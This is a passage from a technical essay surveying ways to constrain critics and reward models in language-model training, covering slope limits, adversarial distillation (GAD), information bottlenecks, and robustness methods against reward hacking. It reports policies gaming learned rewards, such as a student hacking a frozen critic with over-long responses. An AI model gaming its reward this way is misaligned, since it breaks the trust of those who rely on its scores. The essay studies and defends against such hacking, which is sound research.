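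Distance in this encoding has little to do with meaning. Any two different characters are √2 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz critic's scores for "cat" and "bat" can differ by at most 1.41, and the same limit applies to "cat" and "cqt". Adding a space to the front of a 32-character string shifts every later character. A reader would hardly notice, but the change can move the string almost 8 units, and 8 is the largest distance possible.

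Modern language models use embeddings, which are learned vectors that tend to place related tokens closer together. But the distance between two sentences in embedding space still doesn't reliably match how much their meanings differ. Replacing "always" with "never" changes one vector and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly all the vectors and keep the meaning. A slope limit in embedding space therefore allows less change in reward for the one-word edit, where the reward may need to change sharply, than for the paraphrase, where it should stay constant.

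Sampling tokens also blocks the critic's gradient, so the policy usually learns from reward values alone, as the on-policy humanoids did. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Halving every reward doesn't change the result, so a constraint that only scales the reward down has no effect on the policy. The height of a peak hardly matters either. If one response in eight lands on a peak and the other seven score equally, the high-scoring response's adjusted reward is about 2.6 whatever the peak's height. A constraint on the reward helps only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores within a group.

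### A critic trained alongside the student

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's text. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts the critic as a copy of the student with an extra output that turns the last token's hidden state into a score D. For a teacher response y and a student response G to the same prompt, the critic's loss is

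log(1 + e^(D(G) − D(y))).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, which reward models for RLHF normally use. It has the same form as the relativistic loss that R3GAN combines with the R1 and R2 gradient penalties. Chi and colleagues don't report using R1, R2 or any other limit on the critic's slope or information. The only explicit restraint they report is on the student, which is penalized for drifting from a reference model, with a weight of 0.001.

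Chi and colleagues try to match the critic's strength to the student's by making the two networks the same size and training both on the teacher's responses for one epoch before adversarial training starts. The table shows how a student with 7 billion parameters scored when they changed these choices. GPT-4o rated each response against a reference answer, and 50 means parity.

| Training | Score on the main test |
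|---|---|
| Supervised copying of the teacher | 49.2 |
| GAD | 50.8 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 |
| GAD without the critic's warm-up | 49.0 |
| GAD with a critic twice the size | 50.5 |

They also used a learning rate of 0.000001, the rate that Orsini and colleagues found best for critics with no regulariser. The match may mean little because the networks differ so much in size, but training the critic slowly may again substitute for limiting its slope.

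To test the effect of freezing the critic, Chi and colleagues first trained a student by supervised copying. They then trained a critic against the fixed student for two epochs and used that critic as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With a critic that kept training, they saw no sign of hacking over thousands of steps. This fits the view that a frozen critic keeps its false peaks. However, the frozen critic had also spent two epochs learning to reject a stationary student, which Arjovsky and Bottou had shown makes a critic a worse guide. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of freezing the critic from the effect of that earlier training.

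The critic that kept training did not fully match the student to the teacher either. On the main test, the largest GAD student averaged 439 tokens per response, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training. Chi and colleagues selected each model from saved versions whose responses had an acceptable length, so the final scores may not reflect some drift during training.

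### What the critic remembers

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, steady GAD's critic through its data. They prove that the best score for a response is

log(teacher's probability / probability among the critic's negative examples) + a constant for the prompt.

In GAD, all the negative examples come from the current student. Suppose the teacher gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 responses, and the student has learned to give it only once in a million. An optimal critic would then score that answer log 1,000, or about 6.9, higher than a response equally common in both, so the reward would push the student back toward the bad answer.

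Ma and colleagues draw half of each critic batch from earlier comparisons. If the bad answer makes up a tenth of the stored student responses, it makes up about 5 per cent of the negatives, and its best score falls to log 0.02, or −3.9. The policy still learns only from new responses. But the store holds about 16 updates' worth of comparisons, so the critic can still forget older mistakes.

Across two students, three judging models and four test sets, this change raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. In one run, the critic's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once instead of six times. The training settings include a "gradient clip" of 0.2, but this caps the size of a weight update and does not limit the reward's slope.

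Other adversarial systems rely on similar measures. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines stored examples with several critic updates per policy update, and clips each token's reward to a fixed range. Clipping limits how large the reward can get, but not how sharply it can change. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train its critic to reason in text before comparing an expert's answer with the policy's. Because the critic reaches its verdict through sampled text, the verdict has no input gradient, and applying a gradient penalty would require changing the critic's design.

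### An information bottleneck on human preferences

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the bottleneck to an RLHF reward model. Unlike an adversarial critic, this model is trained beforehand on human preferences, is never trained to reject the policy's output, and stays fixed while the policy trains. The bottleneck therefore serves a different purpose than in Peng and colleagues' critic. It is meant to discard features, such as length, that happen to accompany the preferred responses in the training data.

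Here a language model produces the noisy code for each response, and a small network turns the code into a reward. The loss is

−log σ(reward of chosen response − reward of rejected response) + β × (sum of the two responses' divergences from a fixed Gaussian),

where σ converts the difference into a probability. Unlike in the critic, β is a chosen constant and does not adjust itself to a budget.

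To observe overoptimisation directly, Miao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then trained a policy on the smaller models' scores. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the learned score kept rising while the larger model's score fell, especially when the researchers had deliberately flipped 25 per cent of the labels. With the bottleneck, both scores kept rising. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point also helped the ordinary model, but penalty weights above 0.001 restricted the policy too much.

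They then trained on real preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On requests for help, the policy trained with the bottleneck won 54.5 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0 per cent. It won 49.0 per cent and lost 19.5 per cent against a policy trained on an ordinary reward model with a drift penalty, and won 43.1 per cent and lost 23.8 per cent against one trained on an ensemble of reward models.

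The bottleneck also made hacking easier to detect. Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked usually lay far from normal ones in the space of codes, which did not happen with an ordinary reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turn this into a penalty. They record the mean and covariance of the codes for responses from before reinforcement learning, and train the policy on

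reward − γ × (Mahalanobis distance of the response's code from that mean).

Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its usual spread. A shift of 1 counts as 10 in a direction where codes normally vary by 0.1, and as 0.5 where they normally vary by 2.

The penalty addresses the weakness of a slope limit, whose bound loosens with distance. If the reward rises by at most K per unit of this distance d, the penalised reward is at most the reward at the mean plus (K − γ)d. With γ above K, every response would score below the mean code, so the penalty would rule out real improvements as well as distant peaks. A useful γ has to be smaller, and some distant peaks may then still score above the mean code. Miao and colleagues do not limit K, so their system lacks even this bound.

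The next table gives GPT-4's verdicts for policies built on Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages of wins and losses. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Helpfulness: win / lose | Harmlessness: win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck against ordinary model | 71.1 / 13.4 | 69.7 / 5.9 |
| Bottleneck against ordinary model with drift penalty | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 |
| Bottleneck and distance penalty against ordinary model with drift penalty | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
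| Bottleneck and distance penalty against bottleneck alone | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 |

The second row qualifies the claim that the bottleneck is consistently better. On harmlessness, the bottleneck lost to an ordinary reward model with a simple drift penalty, and beat it only when given a penalty of its own. GPT-4 both identified the hacked responses and picked the winners, so both tests would miss a hack that fools GPT-4.

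### Smoothness for reward models

The closest relative of a gradient penalty is in Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. One of their methods shifts the token embeddings by a distance of up to ε in a direction that raises the reward model's loss, then trains on both the original and the shifted version. For small ε, the worst shift raises the loss by about

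ε × (1 − p) × ‖gradient of the score difference between the two responses‖,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct preference. R1 penalises a steep slope however confident the critic is. Here the factor 1 − p is only 0.01 when the model is 99 per cent sure, so the slope around a confidently ranked pair goes almost unpunished.

Tamber and colleagues found that training on embedding shifts of up to ε did not protect well against inserted sentences, which move a text much further than ε. Combining it with training on misspellings, token swaps and insertions reduced reward hacking in RLHF, but that result does not show how much the embedding shifts contributed.

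Another approach trains the reward model to give similar scores to responses with the same meaning. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that swapping the answer formats of mathematical solutions could cut a leading reward model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73. They added a penalty on the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, a range of harmless changes cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 70.6 to 54.1 per cent. The penalised model started lower but lost less accuracy, falling from 66.4 to 57.7 per cent. In alignment tests, its outputs won up to 59 per cent of comparisons.

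By contrast, Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrases added little robustness, so they left them out of their combination. The disagreement may be due to different tests. Wu and colleagues applied fixed changes, while Tamber and colleagues searched through up to 512 successive edits for one that fooled the model.

*HARVE* (2026) limits the slope only in selected directions. Many reward models compute the reward as w · h, where h is the final hidden state, so the slope with respect to h is w. The method finds the average shift in h from good responses to hacked ones that the model scored too highly, and edits w so that the reward changes less in that direction. The reward stays as steep as before in other directions, including those of undiscovered hacks.

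Some methods with similar names or aims do not smooth the reward at all. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how far w would have to move before a response switched from above its group's average reward to below it. The answer is

|reward − group average| / ‖h − group average of h‖,

and responses with a small value get less weight in the policy's update. This ratio is also the average slope of the reward between the group's centre and the response. A Lipschitz constraint keeps the ratio from getting too large, whereas this method distrusts responses for which it is small. It did better than its rivals in most tests, but a response on a narrow, high peak would keep nearly all its weight.

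*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the gradient of the policy's objective with respect to the policy's weights. This favours policies whose performance changes little when their weights change, but it does not make the reward model less steep. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) measures the reward relative to a reference response and squashes it to between 0 and 1. A policy that starts near 0.5 can therefore gain at most about 0.5 from a wrongly high reward, much as in *AMP*.

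Retraining can also remove peaks in the reward without a smoothness term. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for poor responses with high scores, adds about 1,000 of them to the preference data as rejected examples, and trains a new model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have directly tested WGAN-GP's penalty, R1 or spectral normalisation on language rewards. GAD would be a good setting for such a test. Researchers could train its critic with no constraint, with R1 and R2 on the token embeddings, with spectral normalisation and with an information bottleneck, then test each critic both frozen and while it continues to train. Each frozen critic would need as much training as its counterpart had received, and each constraint would need its own learning rate.

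The extra computation need not rule this out, because the noise-based approximation of R1 that Lin, Xia and colleagues used for a very large video critic could also work on token embeddings. The most informative result would be whether a constrained frozen critic lasts beyond the 300 steps at which the unconstrained one failed. Measuring score differences between paraphrases, as well as the critic's slope in embedding space, would show whether a critic that is smooth in that space also gives similar scores to texts with similar meanings.
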